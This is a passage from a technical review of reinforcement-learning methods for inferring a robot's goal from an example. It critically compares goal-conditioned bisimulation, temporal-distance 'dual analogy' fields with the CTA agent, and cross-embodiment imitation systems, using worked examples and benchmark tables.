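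The record also isn't deterministic, because the scripted controller acted with noise and missed its goal in about a fifth of the attempts. If noise disrupts pulling a drawer more than pressing a button, the two tasks have different chances of success even when they usually take equally long. The metric would then put some distance between them, because it compares average rewards and distributions over what happens next.

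The agent might be inferring the goal only from the example's length. Suppose it could press its button in 15 steps or move its drawer to the target in 30. If the example took about 15 steps in a similar layout, the button is the better guess, and the agent could choose it without representing what a button is. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to select examples in which the button and drawer tasks take equally long. If GCB still chose correctly, its encoder would have to capture something besides length.

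Two other parts of the method probably don't explain the difference. The small network that predicts the reward from φ only has to recognise whether a step reaches the goal, and an encoder that counts the remaining steps provides enough information for that. The critic doesn't adjust GCB's encoder, so the encoder can't have learned from the critic's errors how to distinguish tasks.

### Rare rewards

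The blind spot for equal lengths exists even when the distance is exact, but learning can also fail to recover the exact distance, especially if rewards are rare. In GCB's record, a successful attempt contains only one rewarded step if the recording stops at the goal. If attempts average 50 steps and 80% succeed, about 1.6% of all steps would be rewarded. The two steps in a random pair would then have different rewards about 3% of the time, or in roughly 8 pairs out of a batch of 256. For the other 248 or so, the loss only compares encodings with other encodings.

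Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong describe how an encoder can collapse under such conditions in agents that explore while they learn. Until an agent finds a reward, most of its experience is indistinguishable under the loss, and the encoder starts to merge states that will matter later. If it merges all of them, the bound on values implies that every state has the same value, so the representation doesn't indicate where the reward might be.

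They limited the length of the encodings and gave the agent an additional reward when it failed to predict what happened next, which encourages it to explore. They also trained a network to predict the action from the encodings before and after it. This training, called inverse dynamics, needs no reward, so it makes the encoder keep whatever the agent's actions change even before any reward has appeared. With these repairs, their method solved control tasks with visual distractions on which earlier methods had failed.

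Not all of this carries over to goals by analogy. An agent with a fixed record can't explore, so an incentive to explore achieves little. Inverse dynamics should help the encoder distinguish a button from a drawer, since the arm moves differently for each. But for the same reason, it would also make the encoder distinguish a drawer that opens to the east from one that opens to the north. If a network has to recover "push east" from one pair of encodings and "push north" from another, the two pairs can't be identical. Inverse dynamics would therefore bring back some of the excess strictness of the exact relation, unless the network received the drawer's orientation separately.

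Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also experimented with giving the metric a shorter horizon than the value function. In the formula for the distance, this means multiplying the next distance by a factor c smaller than γ. They linked large values of c to unstable encoding lengths and report surprisingly strong results with smaller ones. In theory, the cost is high. Their bound on the difference between two values gains the additional term

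2(γ − c) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

when the reward difference has weight 1. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the term is 180, but values can't differ by more than 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore useless in this case, even though the method may work well. For analogies, a shorter horizon would also reduce the influence of length among tasks that are far from finished. With c = 0.9, tasks of 20 and 40 steps would be only about 1.19 apart instead of 15.04. Tasks of equal length would still be at distance 0.

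A newer proposal in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* replaces the difference between actual rewards with the difference between predicted rewards. The repeated update still converges to a fixed distance, and a theorem in the paper shows that this distance doesn't collapse if the prediction errors have a variance above zero. When every actual reward is 0, imperfect predictions still differ and keep states apart. However, this doesn't ensure that the distances are meaningful. For goals by analogy, two drawers that differ only in colour should have the same encoding, but an error in the predicted reward could separate them just as easily as it could separate a drawer from a button.

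### Fixed and imperfect data

Kim and colleagues raise three objections to using goal-conditioned bisimulation (GCB) with a fixed dataset. Their method competes with GCB, but readers can check each objection against GCB's loss function.

The distance depends on the policy. Suppose the record contains a direct attempt at one drawer, which took 20 steps, and a clumsy attempt at an identical drawer, which took 40. If the distance follows the recorded behaviour, the two tasks are about 15.04 apart, although an optimal policy would treat them alike, so the encoder has learned a difference in skill. GCB's record came from a controller that usually succeeded, so the problem may have been mild there. It would be worse in a record that mixes attempts by experts and beginners.

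Another objection is that the loss's target includes the encoder's own output, which may be wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that such targets can be noisy when the data shift, and that this can make collapse worse. An agent learning from a fixed record can't correct these errors by collecting new data.

The end of an attempt is a particularly weak point. If the recording stops when the arm reaches the goal, no recorded step starts from the finished state. The encoding of that state then appears in the loss for φ only as part of a target, so the loss never corrects it directly. Zang and colleagues use this kind of gap to prove that an encoder can have zero loss and still have the wrong distances. GCB's loss for ψ also depends on the encoding of a finished task, φ(g, g). Subtracting φ(g, g) helped in practice, so the encoder must give finished tasks a usable encoding, but the main loss doesn't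 guarantee this.

Kim and colleagues' third objection is that when rewards are sparse, bisimulation losses tend to merge states with the same immediate reward, which makes it hard to distinguish goals that differ only slightly. The exact distance avoids this because it also takes later rewards into account. But in training, information about a reward has to spread backwards one step at a time through the encoder's own targets. If a drawer should be half open, for example, the agent needs to distinguish that position from ones slightly beyond it, and in both cases nearly all the steps before the end have a reward of 0.

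The objection about sparse rewards and the blind spot for equal lengths both arise because the loss compares tasks through their rewards. More data or better optimisation could reduce the errors in learning the distance, but even a perfectly learned distance would be zero between a 20-step drawer task and a 20-step button task. Instead of comparing rewards, Kim and colleagues describe a task by how many steps its start and its goal are from other states.

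## Do temporal distances give a better account of what two tasks share?

The temporal distance d*(s, g) is the least number of steps an agent needs to get from s to g. With a single reward on arrival and no randomness, the best policy's value is γⁿ for a goal n steps away, so

d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g) = n

If outcomes are partly random, the same formula gives a discounted version of the distance. The star denotes optimal behaviour, so a clumsy attempt in the recorded data doesn't increase the distance between two states. The distance may depend on direction, since shutting a drawer can take fewer steps than opening it.

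### A goal described by its distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by how far it is from every state. In a world with the states s₁ to s_K, the description of g is the list

[d*(s₁, g), d*(s₂, g), …, d*(s_K, g)]

Park and colleagues prove that this list contains enough information to reach the goal by the fastest route. In a deterministic world, for example, the agent can move to whichever next state has the smallest entry. They also prove that the list is the same for any two pictures of the same underlying situation, such as a drawer under a steady lamp and under a flickering one. This second result assumes that no picture could come from two different situations.

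Unlike a flickering lamp, a window that the agent could open is not noise. If the goal is an open drawer in a room with a shut window, the list of temporal distances also counts the steps needed to shut the window. An agent that reused the list for an example's end state would therefore copy the position of the example's window as well as that of its drawer.

### Subtracting the start

Kim and colleagues remove the window by subtraction. They describe a task (s, g) with the function

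α(s, g)(x) = d*(x, g) − d*(x, s)

which they call a temporal distance difference field. For each state x, called a probe, it gives how much further away the goal is than the start. The probes are only points of comparison, and the agent doesn't have to visit them.

Suppose a drawer can be at notch 0, 1 or 2, and a window can be shut or open. Each action moves the drawer by one notch or opens or shuts the window. The distance between two states is then the number of notches the drawer must move, plus 1 if the window must change. The task is to pull the drawer from notch 0 to notch 2, once with the window shut throughout and once with it open throughout.

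| Probe x (drawer, window) | Window shut: d*(x, g) − d*(x, s) | Window open: d*(x, g) − d*(x, s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, shut | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 1, shut | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 2, shut | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| 0, open | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 1, open | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2, open | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The individual distances change with the window, but the differences between them don't. Moving the window takes the same time on the way to the start as on the way to the goal, so that time cancels when the distances are subtracted.

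The single number d*(s, g) would also be unaffected by the window here, but, like GCB, it would confuse tasks of equal length. Opening the window takes one step, and so does pulling the drawer from notch 0 to notch 1. The fields distinguish these tasks. Opening the window gives 1 at every probe where the window is shut and −1 at every probe where it is open. Pulling the drawer one notch gives 1 at notch 0 and −1 at notches 1 and 2, whether the window is open or shut.

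α(s, g) also keeps the single distance as one of its entries. At the start, α(s, g)(s) = d*(s, g), the number of steps the task takes. At the goal, α(s, g)(g) = −d*(g, s), minus the number of steps needed to undo the task.

### When the context matters after all

Suppose the open window blocks the drawer. With the window shut, the task still takes two steps, and its field is still 2, 0, −2 in both rows. With the window open at the start and the end, the agent has to shut it, pull twice and open it again, which takes four steps. The field for this version is 2, 0, −2 at the probes with a shut window but 4, 0, −4 at those with an open one, so the two versions no longer match. That's reasonable, because the agent now has to move the window in the second version, even though the window ends where it began.

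A less desirable mismatch appears if the robot has two arms and can move the drawer and the window at the same time. The total distance is then the larger of the drawer and window distances instead of their sum. At the probe with a shut drawer and an open window, the task with the window shut gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the task with the window open gives 2 − 0 = 2, so the field depends on the window even though the window is irrelevant to the task. Subtraction removes the context exactly only if the context's distance adds to the task's distance.

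### The split into relevant and irrelevant parts

To get invariance without relying on such sums, Kim and colleagues assume in their problem definition that each state has a task-relevant part, which must change for the task to be done, and a task-irrelevant part, or context, which need not. Earlier work divided the state into what the agent can affect and what it can't. Here the division depends on the goal, so a window can be context when the task is to open the drawer and relevant when the task is to close the window.

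The formal model makes two main assumptions. First, a pair (s, g) determines its own relevant and irrelevant parts, so in principle the agent can identify them from its observations. Second, what happens next to the relevant parts depends only on those parts and the action. The model also changes the reward so that the agent earns 1 as soon as the relevant part of its state matches that of the goal. Under these conditions, the optimal value, and therefore the temporal distance, depends only on the relevant parts. This also solves the problem with the two-armed robot, because the distance no longer depends on the window.

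The field compares s and g with other states, so Kim and colleagues need a further condition, Assumption 4.3. Write z(s | g) for the relevant part of s when s is paired with g. For every probe x, the assumption requires

z(x | s) = z(x | g), z(s | x) = z(s | g), z(g | x) = z(g | s)

In their example, the task is to open a drawer with the window closed. In the probe, the drawer is half-open and the window is open. The probe has to count as "drawer half-open" whether the agent compares it with the start or with the goal.

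Proposition 4.4 then states that the field is a *task-endogenous analogy*, which means that it depends only on the relevant parts of s and g, and that the current state together with the field is enough to choose an optimal action. The first half follows by replacing each state in the definition of α with its relevant part. For the second half, take a state s′ that the agent could reach next. Rearranging the definition gives

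d*(s′, g) = α(s, g)(s′) + d*(s′, s)

so the field and the distance back to the current state reveal how far s′ is from the goal. In the grid, an agent at notch 0 with the window shut can pull the drawer or open the window. Pulling gives 0 + 1 = 1 remaining step, and opening the window gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the agent pulls.

Assumption 4.3 is stronger than the example suggests. It sets z(s | g) equal to z(s | x), which doesn't involve g, so if the assumption holds for every task that starts in s, the relevant part of s must be the same for all of them. Suppose opening the drawer counts as one task whether the window is shut or open. Then the relevant part of a state can't include the window. But then the task of opening the window has a start and a goal with the same relevant part, so it counts as finished before the agent has moved. The split can no longer vary with the goal, even though it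 was defined relative to the goal for that purpose.

One way to avoid this problem is to apply the assumption to one task at a time and give each task its own distance. Another is to use ordinary distances and rely on costs that add, as in the grid. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in realistic settings, but they don't discuss this consequence.

The proof also requires that the agent can reach both the start and the goal from every probe in finite time. Opening a drawer satisfies this, but dicing a carrot doesn't, because d*(x, s) is infinite at a probe where the carrot is already diced, and the field is undefined there.

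### From a field to a vector

A robot can't store a number for every possible state, so the field needs a compact form. Kim and colleagues follow Park and colleagues and train two encoders, φ and φ′, whose product approximates the distance. (This φ encodes a single state, unlike the one in GCB.) The approximation is

d*(x, g) ≈ φ(x)ᵀφ′(g)

where the right-hand side multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Two separate encoders are necessary because a single one would give the same result in both directions. Substituting this into the field gives

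α(s, g)(x) ≈ φ(x)ᵀ(φ′(g) − φ′(s))

The probe x appears only in φ(x), so the difference φ′(g) − φ′(s) can represent the whole field. Kim and colleagues call this 256-number vector the *dual analogy*. Its product with φ(x) should give the difference between two distances, so it has a defined meaning, unlike a difference between arbitrary encodings.

They train the encoders with the goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning. The goals come from the record and include the current state, later states of the same attempt and random states. Every attempt therefore reaches some of its goals, so success is less rare than in GCB's record.

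Kim and colleagues' loss trains the value of an action towards the reward plus γφ(s′)ᵀφ′(g), computed with slowly updated copies of the two encoders. Their training targets therefore include the encoders' own output, although they say that, unlike GCB, they avoid this. The remaining difference is that each of their targets concerns the value of one goal, whereas GCB's targets compare the encodings of two randomly paired tasks.

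Three features of the training separate the learned vector from the field in the proposition:

- The agent receives −1 on every step until its whole state equals the goal. The reward in the theory requires only the relevant parts to match, but computing it would require knowing which parts those are.
- The product φ(x)ᵀφ′(g) learns a value, −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) for a goal d steps away, and not d itself. Subtracting such values doesn't cancel the context exactly, even if the costs add. At a probe whose window is c steps from the task's, the entry shrinks by a factor of γᶜ. With γ = 0.99 and a window that takes 50 steps to move, the factor is about 0.61.
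- Different vectors can represent the same field. If some vector v gives φ(x)ᵀv = 0 for every probe, adding it to the dual analogy changes nothing that the training measures. Two tasks with identical fields can therefore still have different vectors.

Kim and colleagues conclude that, in general, they can't guarantee that the dual analogy is invariant to the context, even where the field is.

### A policy with two levels

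Compositional Transduction with latent Analogies (CTA), the agent that Kim and colleagues build on these vectors, has two policies, as HIQL does. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes φ′(g) − φ′(s_t) from the goal and its current state, and compresses the result to 32 numbers.
2. The high-level policy proposes a vector for the change that the agent should bring about over the next k steps.
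3. The low-level policy uses the current state and this proposal to choose an action.

The number k is 10 for household objects, 20 for button puzzles and 30 for moving cubes with the robot. Short changes recur in the record far more often than long ones, so the agent has more examples of each. When Kim and colleagues removed the two levels but kept the rest of the design, the mean success rate over eight environments fell from 56.3% to 29.5%.

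### Predicting combinations that the record lacks

Even with a perfectly invariant vector, the agent may not act correctly. The record may contain a state with the window closed and unlocked, and it may contain many drawer openings, but never the two together. The policy has then been trained on the state and the change separately, and an ordinary network may output any action for this unseen combination. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that learned value functions generalise wrongly to new cases, and proposes building suitable structure into them.

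The structure in CTA is bilinear transduction, which Netanyahu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It encodes the current state (the anchor) and the change (the displacement) separately, and predicts with their product:

h(state, change) ≈ h₁(state) · h₂(change)

For example, suppose both encodings are single numbers, and the agent has learned the value 2 for the first change in state A, 6 for the second change in state A, and 3 for the first change in state B. The second change in state B never occurred. In state A, the second change has three times the value of the first. Because each value is a product of the two encodings, that ratio is the same in every state, so the missing value is 3 × 3 = 9. A network without this structure could fit the three known values and predict anything for the fourth.

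With encodings of b numbers, the agent can infer the missing values only after it has seen at least b states and b changes in every combination. With a small b, it can fill gaps from little data but represent fewer relationships. Kim and colleagues used b = 8. In their tests, a larger b helped in the setting with household objects, and a smaller one helped in the puzzles.

Netanyahu and colleagues' theorem bounds the error on unseen combinations by the training error multiplied by

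κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

Here κ measures how poorly the record covers the combinations, M is the largest value to predict, and σ is small if the encodings barely use some of their dimensions. Even if all three equal 1, the bound allows an error 65 times the training error, so it is useful only when the training error is tiny.

The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are products of this form. Kim and colleagues argue that CTA meets this assumption because its networks have that form, but building a network that way doesn't make the correct answers follow it. In the implementation, the products also pass through another small network before they become a value or an action. The theorem therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

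### Results on OGBench

Kim and colleagues tested CTA on eight robot-arm environments from OGBench. One, *Scene*, contains a drawer, a window, a cube and buttons that lock things. Three others require the arm to rearrange one, two and three cubes respectively. The remaining four are versions of the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. The agents received states as numbers rather than images.

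The comparison included eleven other methods. Some used the goal as given, and others used dual goal representations. One variant of HIQL used the dual analogy but not the bilinear structure. These are success rates in per cent over eight training runs:

| Environment | Best of the eleven | HIQL with dual goals | HIQL with dual analogies | CTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 87 | 87 | 80 | 90 |
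| One cube | 89 | 69 | 74 | 86 |
| Two cubes | 60 | 38 | 30 | 50 |
| Three cubes | 18 | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 95 | 79 | 72 | 94 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 50 | 16 | 50 | 84 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 14 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 12 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Mean | 53.1 | 39.3 | 39.6 | 56.3 |

CTA has the highest mean of any single method, 56.3% against 39.6% for the strongest baseline, the HIQL variant with dual analogies. But other methods did better with two cubes and marginally better with one cube, three cubes and the 3×3 puzzle, and one tied with CTA on the 4×6 puzzle.

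Much of CTA's lead comes from its consistency across environments. Taking the best baseline for each environment gives a mean of 53.1%, about three points below CTA's. That gap depends entirely on the 4×4 puzzle. Without it, the best baselines average 53.6% and CTA 52.3%. On this puzzle, CTA scored about 1.7 times as high as the best baseline, HIQL with dual analogies, which scored 50%. Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 2.5, but they compare CTA with a method that scored 34%.

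In the last three columns, replacing the dual goal with the dual analogy in HIQL barely changed the mean, from 39.3% to 39.6%, but adding the bilinear structure raised it to 56.3%. So on average, subtracting the start helped little without a way to apply the result in new contexts. The exception was the 4×4 puzzle, where subtraction alone raised HIQL from 16% to 50%.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, also found that explicitly using the difference between the current state and the goal added little. They start from a dual goal representation and adjust it to the current state, with extra attention to the features in which the two differ. This improved performance on navigation, but performance on manipulation and puzzles stayed the same or got worse. When they removed the extra attention to differences, navigation performance fell by less than four percentage points. Most of the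 improvement came from the part of the design that controls how strongly the current state can modify the goal's representation.

### Combinations left out of training

The OGBench averages don't isolate performance on unseen combinations, because the record already covers many of the test cases. Kim and colleagues therefore deleted some combinations from the record and tested the agents on those. In the scene environment, they removed every case of opening the drawer while the window was closed and unlocked, along with two similar combinations. In the 4×4 puzzle, they removed five combinations of a button press with a particular pattern of neighbouring buttons. Each deletion removed the last steps before the task was complete, 15 in the scene environment and 20 in the puzzle.

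An agent can avoid an unseen combination by taking a detour. For instance, it can lock the window, open the drawer and unlock the window again, since the record still contains drawer openings with a locked window. The researchers counted such attempts as successes but not as *direct* successes. The rates are in per cent over four training runs:

| Method | Scene, direct | Scene, any route | 4×4 puzzle, direct | 4×4 puzzle, any route |
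|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 19 | 42 | 37 | 69 |
| Implicit Q-learning with dual goals | 51 | 63 | 44 | 55 |
| HIQL with dual goals | 45 | 87 | 35 | 62 |
| HIQL with dual analogies | 48 | 86 | 66 | 95 |
| CTA | 73 | 94 | 80 | 100 |

HIQL with dual analogies is the most informative comparison, because it receives the same vectors as CTA. It usually reached the goal, but in scene it took a detour in nearly half of its successful attempts, while CTA took far fewer detours. This suggests, more strongly than the averages do, that the bilinear structure helps with unseen combinations.

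CTA's lead in scene looks less secure when the three combinations are considered separately. Its direct success was 57%, 83% and 80%, compared with 53%, 79% and 71% for the best baseline on each. The standard deviations were between 4 and 17 points, so none of these leads is clear by itself, but no baseline did well on all three. The deletions also left the earlier part of each attempt in the record, so the agents may still have seen the arm approach the drawer in the supposedly unseen context.

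### Replacing the vectors with GCB's

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues kept CTA's architecture but replaced the dual analogies with GCB's encodings of state-goal pairs. The mean success rate dropped from 56.3% to 1.4%, with a rate of zero in six of the eight environments. They conclude that GCB's encodings fail in offline goal-conditioned learning because they depend on the recorded policy and on matching rewards.

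That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The score of 1.4% is below all eleven baselines, which suggests that some part of the system failed completely. The encodings may have collapsed, or the high-level policy may have been unable to produce useful ones. The test also left out GCB's separate state encoder and used an architecture that Kim and colleagues had designed around their own vectors. GCB did learn from a fixed record in its original experiments, so the conclusion should cover only the use of its encodings as a replacement part in CTA.

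CTA and GCB have not been compared on camera images, which GCB was originally tested on. On five image-based versions of the environments, CTA averaged 31.2%, while plain HIQL averaged 62.0%. CTA did better in the scene environment, with 59% to HIQL's 49%, but failed completely on both puzzles, where HIQL scored 73% and 60%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to encoding the goal image separately. Plain HIQL can compare the current and goal images from the first layers of its network, whereas CTA has to compress the goal image before passing it to the policy.

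When states were given as numbers, CTA performed well on noisier records, averaging 63.2% across five environments, against 47.8% for HIQL with dual analogies. (The averages printed in the paper are lower and don't match the individual scores.) In mazes, which have little irrelevant context, CTA averaged 65.0%, slightly below plain HIQL's 67.0%.

### Using an example in place of the goal

Every agent in these experiments received the true goal. CTA recomputes φ′(g) − φ′(s_t) at each step, which requires g. The results therefore support the claim that CTA can recombine familiar changes with familiar contexts, but they don't test whether it can infer a goal it isn't shown.

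To run such a test, an experimenter could give CTA the same kind of input as Devin and colleagues' plan vectors, with the first difference taken from the example pair:

[φ′(g_a) − φ′(s_a)] − [φ′(s_t) − φ′(s_0)]

Kim and colleagues don't report such a test. They do show that similar tasks can have similar vectors. Among 20,000 pairs of states, the nearest neighbours they picture include two cases of closing the drawer with different window or button states. But these are selected examples from the same room with the same drawer.

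An example from another drawer is harder to use. Suppose a room has two drawers, each shut or open, and opening or shutting a drawer takes one step. At a probe where the first drawer is open and the second is shut, the field for opening the first drawer is 0 − 1 = −1, while the field for opening the second is 1 − 0 = 1. The two tasks have different fields, although a person might offer one as an example for the other. If the drawers are in separate scenes, as in GCB's test, no action leads from one scene to the other, so the distances between them are infinite. A trained network may still give the two openings similar vectors because they look alike, but the definition of the field does not require this.

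GCB's distance can match the two drawers, but it also matches a drawer with a button if both take equally long. Distances from shared states distinguish the drawer from the button, but also the two drawers from each other.

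## What if the example comes from a different body or a different kind of place?

In GCB's test, the example and the agent's task shared a simulator, a robot arm and a type of furniture. A person teaching a robot will often have a less similar example, such as a video of their own hands in their own kitchen. The agent can still reuse what it knows about the objects and actions in a new layout, but the example's actions no longer apply when the body is different. Some settings share only an abstract structure with the example, and in others the goal has no counterpart.

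*Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) defines a method's "generalisation boundary" as the greatest distance from the training conditions at which an agent still reaches a chosen success rate p. In block stacking, the distance could be the number of edits to the list of blocks, so replacing a blue block with a yellow one counts as two (a deletion and an insertion). The definition can hide failures at shorter distances. For p = 0.9, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time at distance 1, 60% at distance 2 and 91% at distance 3 has a boundary of 3. There is also no obvious way to count the edits between a human hand and a gripper, so any ordering of these cases by difficulty is rough.

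### A new layout

Bian, Mendez and Hadfield (2022), in *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals*, built on Devin and colleagues' plan vectors and used the same crafting world. The agent receives a reference run of its list of tasks, performed on a different map. A plan vector encodes everything that is left to do, which can be a lot. Their method, CASE, encodes only the next stretch:

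1. The agent estimates what fraction of its work it has done and finds the state at the same fraction of the reference run.
2. It moves four steps further along the reference, to a waypoint R_I.
3. It computes g_φ(U_t, U_N) − g_φ(R_I, R_T), where U_t is its current state, U_N is its own goal state and R_T is the end of the reference.
4. The policy chooses an action from this difference and the current state.

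Suppose the agent still has to chop a tree and build a house, while the reference only has to build the house after the waypoint. The difference between the two then represents chopping the tree.

But U_N is an image of the agent's own goal, so the agent doesn't have to infer the goal from the reference, which only helps it get there. On tasks that were absent from training, plan vectors averaged 39.2% and the full version of CASE averaged 68.7%. When Bian and colleagues gave the plan-vector agent the goal image in place of the reference, it reached 64.7%. The goal image therefore accounts for 25.5 points of the 29.5-point difference, and the waypoints for about 4. For goals by analogy, 39.2% is the relevant figure, because the plan-vector agent had only the reference.

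### Goals written in symbols

*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal with predicates, which are statements such as on_stove(bowl). The system extracts these from a video of a person and passes them to a planner, which finds actions for the robot. The predicates contain no coordinates or hands, so they can still describe the goal when the kitchen and the body are different.

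The difficulty is that people also change things that aren't part of their goal. In one video, somebody moves a cracker box into the storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The box may belong in storage, or it may just have been in the way. The system tracks every object, cuts the video into segments in which a single object moves, and lists the statements that became true in each. It then compares two explanations for each movement, making the statement true or clearing a path for a later movement. Each explanation gets a score proportional to exp(−w), where w is the effort it would leave unexplained:

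w = cost of the observed movement + cheapest way to finish from where it ended − cheapest way to reach the goal from the start

Suppose the person moved the box 5 units. Storage begins 2 units away, but clearing the bowl's path takes all 5. If the person only wanted the box in storage, they wasted 3 units, and the score is e⁻³, or about 0.05. If they wanted to clear the path, they wasted nothing, and the score is 1. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the system favors the second and leaves the box out of the goal.

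Huang and colleagues recorded 96 videos of 24 cooking tasks in a mock-up kitchen. Their system found exactly the right goal 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the best competing method and 29% for their own system without the path-clearing explanation. Listing everything that was true in the last frame never gave the exact goal. An agent with only an example pair couldn't make this comparison, because the pair contains no movements. Huang and colleagues also ran the system on a robot in a real kitchen. The person in the video had moved a sugar box aside, but in the robot's kitchen the box was already out of the way, so the robot left it alone and cooked the spam. They don't report a success rate for this transfer.

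With hand-written predicates, nobody has to collect matching human and robot recordings, and a person can read the inferred goal before the robot acts. But somebody has to define every region, object and action in advance, and both kitchens have to fit those definitions. The system can't represent a half-open drawer as a goal if its vocabulary contains only "open" and "shut". The system also depends on accurate tracking, and Huang and colleagues excluded videos in which many object positions were missing.

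### When two bodies can be matched

A planner can find new actions for a new body, but a method that learns from the demonstrator's behaviour needs some correspondence between the two bodies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, worked out when one exists. (They are not the team behind CTA.) Their definition resembles an MDP homomorphism, but it only has to preserve optimal behaviour. Let x be the learner's decision problem and y the demonstrator's, with no randomness in either. Then x *reduces* to y if there is a map φ from states to states and a map ψ from actions to actions such that:

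- Any state and action in x that map to an optimal choice in y are themselves an optimal choice in x.
- Every state and action that occurs in optimal behaviour in y has at least one counterpart in x.
- For optimal choices, acting and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then acting.

Two problems are *alignable* if either reduces to the other. When the learner's problem reduces to the demonstrator's, the learner can lift an optimal policy from the demonstrator's problem to its own, as with a homomorphism. Kim, Gu and colleagues prove that, under a further technical assumption, the lifted policy is optimal for the learner.

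A person usually has more joints than a robot, so the reduction has to go from the person to the robot. It can exist if the task needs only movements that the robot can also make, but not if the task needs joints that only the person has. For example, when a person holds a jar in one hand and unscrews its lid with the other, a one-armed robot has nothing that corresponds to the second hand. The optimality theorem also covers only reductions from the learner to the demonstrator, so even when a simpler robot's problem is alignable with the person's, the theorem doesn't guarantee the robot a good policy.

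Alignability requires more than goal inference does. The one-armed robot might wedge the jar in a clamp and twist off the lid. Its behaviour wouldn't match the person's, but "the jar is open" still has a counterpart in its setting. An agent that infers only the end state and finds its own way there needs a map between states, but not between actions.

Several maps may also fit a single task. If both bodies only ever reach straight ahead, a map that swaps left and right works as well as the correct one. Adding a task in which both reach to the left rules out the swapped map. Kim, Gu and colleagues therefore look for one map that fits a whole set of tasks. Their algorithm, GAMA, trains one network to translate the learner's states and actions while a second learns to tell the translated steps from the demonstrator's real ones. GAMA must also reproduce the learner's own demonstrations, which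 rules out translations that look realistic but perform badly.

They tested GAMA on simulated pendulums, jointed arms and snakes. On three pairs of problems with a known correct map, its error was 9 to 56 times smaller than the best competing method's. They also compared it with an influential 2017 method for third-person imitation, which learns features that don't reveal whose viewpoint they come from. GAMA worked both when the camera was turned by 30° and the task was to reach a point, and when the camera was turned by 180° and the arm had to trace letters. The 2017 method worked only in the first case.

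### From videos to robots

More recent systems start from video and don't need the demonstrator's actions. *Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to learning the function G(s, e) directly. Its network takes the robot's current image and two frames, a short time apart, from a video of a different arm, and predicts an encoding of the state that the robot itself should reach next. The robot then searches for actions that its learned world model predicts will lead to that state, and moves on through the video once it is close enough to it.

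The videos showed a Sawyer arm in simulation and a UR5e arm in the real world, and the robot was a Franka arm in both. Using the other arm's future frame directly as the goal failed on every task, so the translation step is essential. He and colleagues also gave the robot its own true future states, which are not available in practice, to measure what the translation costs. These are success rates in per cent:

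| Setting | Goal | Tasks trained with actions | Tasks trained on video only | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Inferred | 31 | 45 | 36 |
| Simulation | True | 34 | 55 | 42 |
| Real arm | Inferred | 43 | 55 | 25 |
| Real arm | True | 55 | 58 | 28 |

Inferring the goal, rather than being given the true one, lowered the robot's success rate by 3 to 12 points. On new tasks in simulation the drop was 6 points, but the robot failed 58% of the time even with the true goal, so carrying out the task was the bigger problem. The comparison is cleaner than GCB's because both kinds of goal use the same encoding. Still, He and colleagues tuned the robot's world model to the inferred goals, which may have narrowed the gap.

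The better of two earlier methods succeeded on new tasks only 4% of the time in simulation and 5% on the real arm, although it did better than Demo-JEPA on tasks trained with actions. The real arm was tested on only two new tasks, with 20 attempts at each. A Sawyer arm also resembles a Franka arm much more than a human hand does. In simulation, He and colleagues even created the training pairs by making one arm's gripper retrace the other's path.

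*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results with human video. A two-armed robot watches one recording of a person doing the task and estimates its own progress through it. The robot predicts what its cameras should see next, then derives its actions from those predicted images. It succeeded 62% of the time on new tasks, compared with 19% for the best competing method given the same video and 17% for the best given only a written instruction.

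The intermediate images account for much of this. A version that went straight from the video to actions succeeded 34% of the time. Adding the estimate of progress raised the success rate to 43%, and deriving actions from predicted images raised it to 62%. The rate fell by only 4 percentage points when Chen, Wang and colleagues substituted unfamiliar objects and by 6 when they changed the scene.

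However, HOST receives a video of the whole procedure and a written instruction, rather than just an example pair. The 62% therefore doesn't measure how well it could infer a goal from a start and an end alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested only one robot, and they note that a video doesn't convey how hard to press or grip.

*Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) describes a system that doesn't need matching human and robot recordings. It follows a few moving points through a video of a human and discards the appearance of the hand. It then generates a video of the robot moving along the same paths and turns the video into actions. This transfers a movement, so it helps less when the robot's drawer slides in another direction and only the goal should carry over.

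The methods differ widely in the data they need for training and what they receive at test time:

| Method | Data for training | Input for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| CASE | Pairs of expert runs of the same tasks on different maps, with actions | A reference run and the agent's own goal image |
| Motion reasoning | No human–robot pairs, but a hand-written planning vocabulary | A human video |
| GAMA | Unpaired runs of the same set of tasks by both bodies, with actions | Demonstrations by the other body |
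| Demo-JEPA | Time-aligned videos of both arms, plus actions for the robot's own arm | A video of the other arm |
| HOST | Pairs drawn from 193,462 robot runs, then 5,847 human videos matched to robot runs by task | A human video and an instruction |

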